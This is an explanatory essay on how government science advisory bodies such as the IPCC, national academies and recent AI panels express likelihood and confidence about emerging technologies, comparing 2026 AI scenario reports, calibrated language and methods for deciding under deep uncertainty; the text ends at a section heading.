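# How Government Science Advisers State and Revise Their Confidence About New Technology

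## Who advises governments on new technology, and what a stated confidence means

Governments regularly have to decide whether to fund, restrict, buy or prepare for technologies that nobody yet understands well. For help they turn to advisory bodies, which are official or officially commissioned groups that assess the science but do not make the rules. An advisory body reviews the research and reports its conclusions and how sure it is of them. It may express that confidence as a number, a word such as "likely" or "plausible", or a remark that something is decades away. Ministers, legislators and agencies then act on the stated confidence, sometimes years after publication. How much they should rely on it depends on who wrote the report and what the writers meant.

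### The advisory bodies

National academies study questions that others pay them to answer. In the United States, federal agencies are the main sponsors, and the National Academies say a sponsor has no control over a study once the two sides have agreed on its task and budget. A committee of unpaid experts writes the report, anonymous reviewers check it, and the finished text counts as a product of the Academies as a whole. The committee may recommend action if its evidence supports doing so. The National Academies decline studies when there is too little evidence, which affects new technologies most. They do not revise a published report when the science changes, though they may study the topic again, so the confidence stated in a report is always as of its publication date.

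Chief scientists' offices are part of government. In Britain, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser is a civil servant who advises the prime minister and the cabinet. At the United Nations, a Scientific Advisory Board does similar work for the Secretary-General. The person who asks for this advice is also its main reader, and much of it stays private.

Interagency committees bring together departments that work on the same subject. The US National Science and Technology Council, which the president chairs, coordinates science policy across federal agencies, and its committees publish reports in the council's name. Departments that sign such a report often have programmes and budgets that depend on it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the same pressure at the UN in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape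 Global Governance*. He writes that UN entities compete for shrinking donor money and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) belongs to its 195 member states, whose representatives make the major decisions in plenary. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write its reports from published literature, and they do not tell policymakers what to do, according to the fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024). A companion fact sheet on how the IPCC approves reports (IPCC, 2024) explains that governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in consultation with the authors, but accept the full chapters as a whole. Governments as well as scientists have therefore agreed to the wording of the summary, which is the part most people read.

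Delegates argue over the wording of certainty. The chapter *Uncertainty* (2022), from a scholarly volume on the IPCC, gives examples from the approval plenary of July and August 2021. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a statement about human influence on the climate. Delegates agreed to apply the word to the warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land instead of the broader "climate system". Germany, by contrast, asked why one finding was called "virtually certain" when it could have been stated as fact.

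No government has signed the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain commissioned it from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio after hosting the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and provides its secretariat (UK government, 2025). More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second edition, had full discretion over its content and make no specific policy recommendations. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility. But according to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or any supporting government, so no particular person has endorsed the word when the report calls an outcome "plausible".

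Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University classes this work as evidence synthesis, which he distinguishes from producing new evidence and from forming a scientific consensus. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) credited the IPCC with forming consensus on climate and found no body that did so for AI. The UN General Assembly has since created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, the Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, on the Secretary-General's recommendation, and the panel's findings need no UN approval.

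The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) takes responsibility for the text of its July 2026 preliminary report and describes it as a broad consensus. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and it does not expect any of them to endorse every point. A commentary in Tech Policy Press, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticizes the panel for not explaining how members decide on the content when they disagree. Without that explanation, a confident sentence could reflect either near-unanimity or a narrow majority.

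The two AI bodies also have people in common. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two of the safety report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are panel members. So agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

None of these bodies can license a drug, recall a product or fine a company, as a regulator can. A regulator must also decide the case in front of it, whereas an advisory body may answer that there is not yet enough evidence. Intelligence agencies also inform decisions without making rules, but they collect secret information, often about what other states intend, and report mostly in secret to a small number of officials, so outsiders cannot check the basis for their judgements. IPCC authors, by contrast, assess published literature and thousands of experts review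 their drafts, while the UN panel's mandate excludes military AI. Like the IPCC, American intelligence analysts distinguish the chance of an event from the soundness of the judgement about it.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the stated probability that something is true or will happen. Confidence is how well founded a finding is, judged by the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts. A fair coin has a 50% likelihood of landing heads, and confidence in that figure is high because coin tosses are well understood. A specialist asked whether an untried technology will work within ten years may also answer 50%, but with low confidence, because there is little evidence and an equally well-informed colleague might answer 20% or 80%.

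New evidence changes a low-confidence estimate more than a high-confidence one. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the chance that the next trial succeeds, after *s* successes in *n* trials, as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For a coin that has landed heads 1,000 times in 2,000 tosses, this gives 1,001/2,002, or 50%. Three more heads in a row raise the estimate only to 1,004/2,005, or about 50.1%. For an industrial process that nobody has tried, the rule also gives 1/2, or 50%, but three successes in a row raise the estimate to 4/5, or 80%. Evidence about a technology rarely comes as a neat series of trials, so this is only an illustration, but a government that bases policy on a low-confidence 50% should expect the estimate to change before long.

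Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) turned the distinction into rules for climate scientists in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. They warn against reading confidence as a probability. They also tell authors who do not know how likely something is to describe the evidence and how far experts agree, rather than write "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66% on the IPCC's scale.

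### Calibration, horizons and reviews

Calibrated language uses words with published, fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Calibration, by contrast, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated body labels twenty forecasts "likely", about thirteen or more of them should come true. A single forecast cannot show whether a body is well calibrated, because an event with a 20% probability still happens one time in five.

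The horizon of a forecast is the date or period to which it applies. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, usually given without a probability. Bengio and colleagues describe three scenarios for AI with a horizon of 2030, in which progress slows or plateaus, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically. They call all three plausible, which doesn't help a reader choose which one to plan for.

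A review date is set in advance for reconsidering an assessment. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has something close to one, since its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the page presenting its *Preliminary Report*. Whether a body can keep such a date depends on who sets its schedule. On 4 December 2026 the IPCC's member governments agreed a budget for 2027 but again put off deciding when the next three assessment reports will appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). They have been deadlocked over whether all three should come out in time for the global stocktake, the periodic review of progress under the Paris climate agreement, which is due to conclude in 2028.

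A revision trigger is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that reopens an assessment regardless of the review schedule. For example, a panel might commit to reconvening as soon as an AI system passes a particular test.

### Five questions for a forecast

Suppose an advisory body writes, in a familiar style, that "human-level AI is unlikely in the foreseeable future". A minister who has to act on this needs answers to five questions that the statement leaves open.

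1. What exactly is the event? "Human-level" could mean holding a conversation, doing one office job or doing all of them. AI abilities are uneven enough for the choice to decide the answer. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues described systems that performed at gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and struggled to count the objects in a picture.

2. By what date? Suppose the authors privately think the chance is 3% in any given year. Over five years that adds up to about 14%, which is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. Over thirty years it comes to about 60%, which is "about as likely as not". The same belief yields two different words, and "foreseeable" does not settle which one applies.

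3. How probable is it? On the IPCC's scale "unlikely" covers everything from 0% to 33%. A government might reasonably ignore a 1% chance of a large upheaval and start preparing at 30%. If the authors have not adopted a published scale, the word is looser still.

4. What is the judgement based on? It could be a trend in test results, a survey of specialists or a conversation among the committee's members. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask IPCC authors for a "traceable account", a description in the text of the evidence and agreement behind each key finding. With such an account a later reader can see which part of the argument has given way.

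5. What would change it? Without a named observation or date, the authors have no occasion to return to the forecast, and officials may go on citing it long after its basis has gone.

A better version could still be short. The body could say there is a 15% probability that, by the end of 2032, one AI system will do nine-tenths of the tasks on a published list of office jobs as well as trained staff and at lower cost. It could explain that 15% is the median answer of thirty specialists, and that it has low confidence in the figure because their answers ranged from 2% to 60%. It could promise to meet again if any system completes half the list before 2029. These figures are also invented, and a real body might get them badly wrong. But people could find out if it did, whereas hardly any event could show that the original sentence was mistaken.

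A reader can put the same five questions to any official assessment, whether its subject is AI, the climate, genomics, nanotechnology or quantum computing.

### When the technology outruns the wording, or lags it

If advisers describe a technology as distant and it arrives soon, governments will lack the laws, staff or safeguards they would otherwise have prepared. This is more likely when the technology advances quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, a reported task length would be too low by a factor of three to eight after one year. Bengio and colleagues reported a change of that order within a year, from tasks that take a human programmer under ten minutes to tasks of about half an hour. The IPCC's assessment cycles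 last six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If the slower doubling rate held for a six-year cycle, task lengths would grow more than a thousandfold, which helps explain why the UN panel reports every year and can issue thematic briefs in between.

Advisers can also make the opposite mistake, which draws less attention. They may tell ministers that a device is likely within five years when it takes twenty-five. In the meantime, the government may write rules for a product that nobody sells, and officials who remember the episode may discount the next warning.

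Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma, in which policymakers must choose between acting before the evidence is clear and waiting until it may be too late. They warn that acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed. The UN panel uses the same term in its executive summary but mentions only the risk of waiting. A minister who read only that summary would see a stronger case for early action than one who read the safety report by Bengio and colleagues.

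An unexpected outcome does not prove that a forecast was bad. On the IPCC's scale, an event described as "unlikely" can have a probability as high as one in three. When such an event happens, it is often fairer to ask whether the advisers' wording gave ministers any reason to prepare for it than to fault the forecast itself.

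## Choosing between a probability, a set of scenarios and no forecast

An advisory body must first decide whether to give a probability, describe several scenarios without saying how likely each is, or report only the present evidence. Four groups writing about AI made this decision in 2026. Three looked ahead to 2030. Only one included probabilities for AI progress, which it took from other people's surveys.

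### Four AI reports from 2026

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, published a working paper in February. It represents the views of its authors, not of member governments. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four scenarios for the most advanced systems:

- If progress stalls, AI in 2030 does roughly what it could do in late 2025. It quickly finishes some tasks that take a person hours, but needs a lot of human support.
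- If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for clearly defined jobs of hours or days.
- If progress continues at its recent pace, AI completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month at a computer.
- If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

The authors call all four scenarios plausible and state that "probabilities are not assigned to the different scenarios", because the future of AI is too uncertain.

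They did have some evidence about likelihood from interviews with nine specialists, whose expectations for 2030 matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, though some also thought a halt or an acceleration plausible. They report this leaning in a short section near the end and leave it out of the executive summary. They did not ask for a probability in any of the eight interview questions in their annex, so they had no numbers to report.

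The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reprints the four scenarios and pairs each with a historical parallel. The parallel for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, and the parallel for acceleration is DNA sequencing. The report sees "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely" and adds numbers from outside forecasters. In one study, experts gave AI a 50% chance of scoring 55% by 2027, and a 50% chance of scoring 75% by 2030, on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In another study, participants estimated the chance that progress would speed up so much that six years of advances would take two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists skilled at forecasting. Neither study put odds on the four scenarios, so readers still cannot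 tell how likely a stall is.

The two February reports are also less independent than they look, because seven of the nine specialists interviewed for the OECD paper worked on the safety report too, Bengio as chair and six as senior advisers.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June by Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five scenarios in three groups. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, it matches most people at most of these tasks. In Take-Off, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The office writes that "estimations of the likelihood of each scenario are outside the scope".

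Its key findings nevertheless include judgements of likelihood. The office expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level by then, so the office evidently thinks this scenario is less likely than not, though it does not say so in the scenario itself.

In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed possible developments in AI over the short, medium and long term, without dates, probabilities or a scale of confidence. One short-term item is the mainstream adoption of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues had already called such systems mainstream five months earlier. The panel also names subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", such as whether productivity gains in single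 tasks will add up across a whole economy. On that question it quotes other people's forecasts, from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. The panel describes one of these forecasts, a median of 1.2% a year, as AI's contribution to productivity growth in its main text but as total productivity growth in a footnote. A finance ministry would need to check the original survey before using the figure.

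### Building the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, with more than 70 experts. It began with five "critical uncertainties", its term for very important factors that are hard to predict: AI capability, ownership of and access to the systems, safety, the level of use, and geopolitics. For each one it drew an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030. Choosing one end of each axis gives 32 possible worlds.

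The team then compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations that were implausible or inconsistent. A world in which AI barely improves but replaces most office workers, for example, might fail this check. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they judged "most diverse and informative", not the five most likely. The other eight had also passed the check, so readers cannot assume that a future the office left out is implausible.

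For the 2026 edition the office kept the method but gave job losses their own axis, making six axes and 64 possible combinations of extremes. It also added a scenario called Augmented Growth, an economic boom in which AI creates many new jobs, to balance risks with opportunities. Because the office added it for balance, its inclusion isn't evidence that a boom has become more likely.

The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. Even the lowest capability score means systems "substantially more capable than those available today", so none of the five scenarios covers a stall, which Hobbs and colleagues had called plausible in February. The difference may be partly because the OECD analysis stops at October 2025. Although the office had put likelihood outside its scope, it made a judgement about likelihood when it set the bottom of the scale.

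### Why advisers prefer scenarios

Advisers usually justify scenarios by deep uncertainty. The IPCC defines this as a situation in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its outcomes are, or how to value them. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history written mostly by people who have served as IPCC authors, describes how the idea entered climate assessments. AI fits the definition well because researchers disagree about whether ever larger training runs will keep producing better systems, and people disagree about whether faster growth would make up for widespread job losses.

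Climate scientists argued about the same choice in 2000, when the IPCC published a set of scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions. Some researchers pressed for probabilities, or at least for a "most likely" scenario. The scenario team refused, arguing that emissions depend on technology and on what societies decide, and that people may change their decisions after reading a forecast. The same could happen with AI. If a government publishes a high probability of mass unemployment and then acts on the forecast to prevent it, the forecast may turn out wrong. The British scenarios also deliberately leave out any intervention by the UK government, so probabilities attached to them would apply only if the government did not intervene.

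Scenarios of this kind are also hard to assign probabilities to, because the probabilities of a set of outcomes add up to 100% only if the outcomes do not overlap and none is missing. Hobbs and colleagues say that their four scenarios are not exhaustive, and that progress could run fast until 2027 and then stop. The Government Office for Science says that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios. Detail also lowers a scenario's probability. If a scenario fixes six features of the world, each with an independent 50% chance, its probability is 1 in 64, or under 2%. A minister could easily ignore the scenario because of this figure, even though every other scenario in the set would have a similarly low probability.

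Another problem with probabilities is false precision, since a figure of 17% drawn from nine interviews looks like a measurement. Supporters of scenarios also criticise "predict-then-act" advice, in which experts first agree on a forecast and officials then choose the best policy for it. They argue that the need to agree encourages experts to understate their doubts and leads people who dislike the policy to attack the science.

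Scenarios let officials test a plan against several futures and find weaknesses that a single central forecast would hide. In Slow Burn, job losses stay mostly among junior staff in fields such as software and customer service, and a modest retraining scheme could cope. In Transformation Economy, AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers by 2030, with most of the change happening within a year or two, and the same scheme would fail.

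Evidence may never settle what AI will do in 2030, but it can make some futures much less likely than others, which a set of scenarios without probabilities cannot show. The Government Office for Science therefore goes too far when it writes that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data. New evidence since 2023 led the Office to rewrite all its scenarios.

### Why readers need probabilities

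Readers who are given scenarios without probabilities have to supply their own. The simplest method is to treat every scenario as equally likely, but the result then depends on how the writers divided up the future. In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues describe three possibilities, one of which combines a slowdown and a plateau, so equal weights imply a one-third chance of slow or stalled progress. Their chapter on 2030 presents the OECD's four scenarios, and equal weights there imply a one-half chance. With the five British scenarios, the chance of a slowdown would be two-fifths.

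"Plausible" also covers too wide a range of probabilities. Suppose a government could spend £200 million on preparations that would prevent a £2 billion loss if AI progress accelerated and would be useless otherwise. On average, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of acceleration is above 10%, because 10% of £2 billion is £200 million. At 5%, the preparations would prevent an expected loss of £100 million, which is less than they cost. At 50%, they would prevent an expected loss of £1 billion. An adviser could call acceleration plausible in either case, so the minister can't decide from that word alone whether to spend the money.

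Finally, nobody can check an unweighted scenario against what happens. The OECD scenarios treat both a stall and an acceleration in AI progress as plausible, so neither outcome would show them to be wrong. The FrontierMath forecast, by contrast, could be checked. By July 2026 the UN panel was reporting a best score of 88% on the benchmark, above the median forecast for 2030. One such miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, but it does show that AI progress in mathematics was faster than informed people expected. The panel's own short-term list can't be tested this way because it has no dates or odds.

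Supporters of probabilities can also answer the charge of false precision. An adviser can present a probability as a belief rather than a measurement and attach low confidence to it. Experts may be reluctant to give numbers under those conditions, but the nine OECD interviewees were willing to say what they expected in 2030, which implies that they thought some outcomes more likely than others.

### Ranges, weights and robust policies

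The simplest middle course for advisers is to give a range, which shows how much the evidence leaves open. Bengio and colleagues report that the computing power developers need to reach the same AI performance falls about threefold each year, but that the evidence allows anything from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, a twofold yearly improvement compounds to 16-fold and a sixfold one to nearly 1,300-fold. A range that looks fairly narrow for one year is therefore almost useless by 2030, but it does show ministers that they should not base a long-term rule on a fixed amount of computing power.

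Another compromise is to assign probabilities to broad groups of outcomes but not to detailed scenarios. The three British groups would suit this, because they differ mainly in the share of cognitive tasks at which AI matches or beats people. If the boundaries between the groups were sharper, experts could divide 100% among them, and officials could still use the five scenarios to test their plans.

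However, the scenarios have to differ on the factor that matters to the decision. The survey behind the UN panel's 1.2% figure asked economists and others about growth overall and under different speeds of AI progress. Most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same speed, because they differed less over how far AI would advance than over how labour markets would absorb it. A treasury with perfect odds on the speed of AI progress would still face most of the uncertainty about growth.

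A third approach, which researchers call decision-making under deep uncertainty, starts with the policy and works back to the odds. Analysts compare several policies across many futures and look for one that performs acceptably in all of them, rather than the best one for the most expected future. The table illustrates this with invented figures. Each entry is a policy's total cost to the country in millions of pounds, including damage it fails to prevent. Regret is the extra cost of a policy compared with the cheapest policy in the same scenario, and the last column shows each policy's largest regret.

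| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Small programme, built to expand | 100 | 150 | 350 | 900 | 300 |
| Full programme now | 500 | 500 | 500 | 600 | 500 |

Doing nothing is cheapest if progress stalls or slows, but costs £1,400 million more than the full programme if progress accelerates. The small programme costs at most £300 million more than the best choice in any scenario, so a cautious government can pick it without estimating probabilities.

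The government could instead use the same table to choose the programme with the lowest average cost, and it would need only a rough probability to do so. The small programme has the lowest average cost as long as the chance of acceleration is between one in twelve and one in three, however the remaining probability is divided among the other three scenarios. Experts who cannot agree on a single figure might well agree on that range.

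Governments have used these methods on water and floods. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states compared strategies for managing the Colorado River's water by how far each reduced the basin's vulnerabilities. The Dutch national government and flood managers in New Zealand use a version called adaptive pathways, in which planners design a policy to change as new information arrives. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, the aim of these methods is for people to agree on what to do even if they never agree on the underlying facts. The paper recommends wider use of the methods and lists successes, so it isn't a neutral test of how often they work.

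Using scenarios still requires judging which futures are likely enough to include. If the analysts had left out acceleration as too far-fetched, the table's largest regret from doing nothing would fall to £50 million, and doing nothing would look like the cautious choice.

### The evidence dilemma

Time pressure makes the choice harder. The evidence dilemma between acting early and waiting arises because a technology keeps changing while researchers design, run and publish studies of it. Many harms also show up only after the public has started using a system. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a group that tests AI systems, of the length of software tasks that leading systems complete with about a 50% success rate. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. By the time a two-year study begun in March 2024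 came out, hardly anyone would still have been using the systems it described.

Acting early also has risks. Bengio and colleagues warn against overreacting to technical advances that may not lead to practical uses. They report that healthcare AI systems that match human diagnosis in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training before they are widely used. A government that wrote rules as soon as the research appeared would be regulating a product that few hospitals had, and might regulate it badly.

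The UN panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but that scientists poorly understand how large the risk is. An attack would be the most conclusive evidence, but several AI companies took precautions without waiting for one. In 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, the companies released the models with extra safeguards. They could act without a probability because the safeguards' drawbacks were small compared with the possible harm, and because a company can relax them later if the fear proves unfounded.

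Waiting makes sense when better evidence is likely to arrive before the harm does and while the remedy will still work. Otherwise, a minister who asks for more research has in practice chosen to do nothing. Uncertainty also gives opponents of a policy an argument for delay, as it has in climate politics. An assessment that calls every outcome plausible makes delay easier to argue for, because anyone can cite the outcome that suits them.

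### Which decisions need odds

A government needs probabilities when estimates that informed people consider reasonable would lead it to different choices. To find out whether they would, officials can work out the probability at which a policy becomes worth its cost, as in the £200 million example, and compare it with the available estimates. For example, superforecasters put the chance of a dramatic speed-up in AI progress at 8%, and AI forecasting experts put it at 20%. If a precaution becomes worth its cost at 1%, the government should take it, whichever group is right. If the threshold is 50%, the government should not take it. If the threshold is 12%, the two estimates lead to opposite choices, and the government needs to know why the groups disagree and whose record is better.

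A government usually needs probabilities to decide on expensive commitments that are hard to reverse and worthwhile in only some futures, such as building power stations for data centres or retraining a large part of the workforce in advance. It also needs them to divide a fixed budget between unrelated dangers, such as AI failures and pandemics, because a list of scenarios for each gives it no way to compare them.

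Cheap, reversible steps usually do not need a probability, and neither do measures that help in every scenario, such as better national statistics on how firms use AI. Exercises meant to find weak points in an existing plan do not need one either. A varied set of scenarios is more useful for all of these, and advisers should choose scenarios that would strain the plan in different ways.

An advisory body should decline to forecast when it can't define the event clearly enough for anyone to say later whether it happened. It should then describe the evidence and say what is missing. Weak evidence alone is a poorer reason to decline. If a minister's decision depends on the probability of an event, and the advisers can only place it between 5% and 50%, they should give that range and say they have low confidence in it. The minister will have to assume some probability anyway, and without the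 range will probably have to guess.

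## Rating the evidence and setting a confidence level

An adviser who reports "low confidence" should be able to explain why it isn't medium. Climate scientists have the most developed procedure for choosing a confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues set it out in their 2010 guidance note, and IPCC authors applied it to thousands of findings in the fifth and sixth assessment reports. They assess the evidence, assign a confidence level and, for some findings, estimate a probability.

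### The IPCC procedure

A chapter team first words its finding, which should be general enough to fit the evidence but specific enough to be meaningful. The team then works through up to four steps.

1. Rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually strongest when several independent lines of good work point the same way, as thermometers, satellites and shrinking glaciers do for global warming.

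2. Rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Ürge-Vorsatz (2026), in *Introduction to IPCC processes*, describes this as agreement in the literature, so a unanimous chapter team should not call agreement high if the published studies conflict.

3. Combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels: very low, low, medium, high or very high.

4. Add a likelihood term only if statistical analysis, model results or a structured survey of experts can support a probability.

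Mastrandrea and colleagues plot the ratings for evidence and agreement on a grid of nine cells, with confidence rising towards the corner where evidence is robust and agreement is high. They do not assign a confidence level to each cell, and they accept that teams may reach different levels from the same pair of ratings. Their instructions on what to publish cover six of the nine cells.

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
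|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability, if possible | Confidence or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific instruction | No specific instruction | Confidence or probability, if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Evidence and agreement ratings only | No specific instruction | Confidence or probability, if possible |

Many claims about a new technology would fall into the three cells that have no specific instruction, because the studies are recent and specialists are partly divided. For these claims, authors have only the general rule to give a confidence level when they can. They should also reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern and explain why they are reporting such weak findings.

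In the last step, authors choose from ten likelihood terms. The three marked with an asterisk are optional additions that the IPCC used in its fourth assessment.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
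| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so an event with a 97% probability is "likely", "very likely" and "extremely likely" at once. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy and prefer that authors with enough information give a figure or a range, such as 90–95%.

The note is not quite consistent about when authors may give a probability. According to one paragraph, they need not state their confidence alongside a probability if that confidence is high or very high, which implies that they may publish a probability with lower confidence if they state it. According to a later paragraph, their confidence should be high or very high before they assign a likelihood at all. The working group co-chairs, who wrote the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) and a companion annex, took the stricter view. Under that view, an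 IPCC team could not tell a minister that an event has a probability of 5% to 50% and that the team has low confidence in the range.

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and recommended that its authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes and only with sufficient evidence. There is a good reason for this strict rule, but it leaves ministers to make their own guesses when outcomes are poorly defined or evidence is insufficient, which is when guessing is hardest.

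### Two teams rate one claim about AI

Suppose two careful teams rate the claim that "AI systems will complete month-long software projects by 2030". They first have to agree on what it means. Say they agree it means that, by the end of 2030, at least one AI system will be able to complete, without help, half of a set of projects that each take an experienced programmer about 160 working hours.

The main evidence is METR's measurements of task length. By February 2026, leading AI systems completed 12-hour software tasks about half the time. Reaching 160 hours takes a 13-fold increase, or slightly less than four doublings. If the length doubles every four to seven months, the pace the UN's AI panel cites, AI systems will get there between spring 2027 and spring 2028. Even at one doubling every 15 months, they would get there by the end of 2030.

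There are reasons for doubt. The test tasks are self-contained and easy to grade, whereas a month-long project usually involves changing requirements and other people's code. The trend also tracks tasks that the systems complete only half the time. If they could reliably finish only tasks a fifth as long, they would need about six doublings to reach month-long tasks, and they would get there in time only if each doubling took no more than nine or ten months. The nine specialists the OECD interviewed were also divided between its scenarios in which progress slows and in which it continues, and AI completes month-long tasks only in the second.

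Team A rates the evidence as medium. It counts the test results, the experience of firms that use AI to write code, and the published forecasts as separate lines of evidence, but none is conclusive. It also rates agreement as medium, because specialists disagree about the speed of progress but hardly at all about its direction. The guidance has no specific instruction for that combination, and the team settles on medium confidence.

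Team B rates the evidence as limited because most of the forecasts extrapolate from the same test results, and so are not independent, and because nobody has yet run the tests on month-long projects. It rates agreement as low because the interviewed specialists were split on whether AI will be able to handle month-long projects. Under the guidance, Team B should publish its two ratings without a confidence level.

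The teams differ over which sources are independent and which disagreement counts. The guidance leaves both to their judgement, so neither team has made a mistake. Team A can put "medium confidence" in its summary, and a minister may take that as a reason to prepare. Team B may leave the claim out of its summary as too weakly supported. Under the strict rule, neither team is allowed to add a likelihood term, even if every member privately thinks the chance is about 70%.

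Either team could reach high confidence by weakening the claim, for example to "AI systems will complete longer software tasks in 2030 than in 2026". Hardly anyone would dispute that, but it would not help a minister. In its earlier guidance, from 2005, the IPCC warned against making findings trivial in order to raise confidence in them. A better option is to split the claim into a condition and its consequence and rate each separately, as Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to do. Both teams could have high confidence that AI systems will pass the test by the end of 2030 *if* task lengths keep doubling at least every 15 months. They could then report how sure they are that the doubling will continue, so readers would see that they disagree about that.

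### From 1990 to the seventh assessment

In the IPCC's first assessment report, in 1990, only the working group on physical science used calibrated language, according to *Uncertainty*. The group on the impacts of climate change began stating its confidence in the second report. Moss and Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, but the third working group, which covers ways of cutting emissions, did not adopt it.

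All three groups used the next version, IPCC (2005), though they used different parts of it. The physical scientists mostly gave likelihoods, the impacts group mixed likelihood with confidence, and the emissions group described evidence and agreement. Confidence levels in this version stood for odds of being right:

- Very high confidence meant at least 9 chances in 10.
- High confidence meant about 8 in 10.
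- Medium confidence meant about 5 in 10.
- Low confidence meant about 2 in 10.
- Very low confidence meant less than 1 in 10.

Authors therefore had two scales for much the same thing, and could describe a finding with a 95% chance of being right as either "very likely" or held with "very high confidence". The InterAcademy Council objected to confidence levels that assigned subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. In 2010 Mastrandrea and colleagues kept the five levels but removed the numbers. They also told authors to judge the type, quality and consistency of the evidence, whereas the 2005 guidance had asked mainly about its amount. Removing the numbers can mislead anyone comparing reports, because "medium confidence" meant roughly even odds in the fourth assessment of 2007 and has had no numerical meaning since.

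The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for its sixth assessment to stay consistent with the fifth, and does not appear to have replaced it for the seventh. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing from the organisers of a workshop on assessment methods held in Reading in February 2026, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. The Panel has not endorsed the briefing. The workshop aimed partly to recommend how systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies by a published method, could improve the IPCC's treatment of uncertainty. The IPCC says the recommendations go to authors, officials and the Panel.

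A change could therefore still come, but perhaps after many authors have started work. Teams were already working on the cycle's first product, a special report on cities, and the report's leaders planned to use the workshop's recommendations as far as they could. The IPCC's general procedures, last thoroughly revised in 2010 and 2011, are also due for review. But governments are struggling to agree on much simpler matters. According to Carbon Brief, their October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on the timetable for the main reports.

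The workshop briefing also says that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood, because doing so takes human judgement and knowledge that researchers may not have published yet. It cites research in which general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident. It attributes such limits to the way AI systems work and says that incremental improvements will not remove them. This is a forecast about a new technology, but the briefing gives it no date, likelihood or confidence level.

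### Intelligence, food safety and medicine

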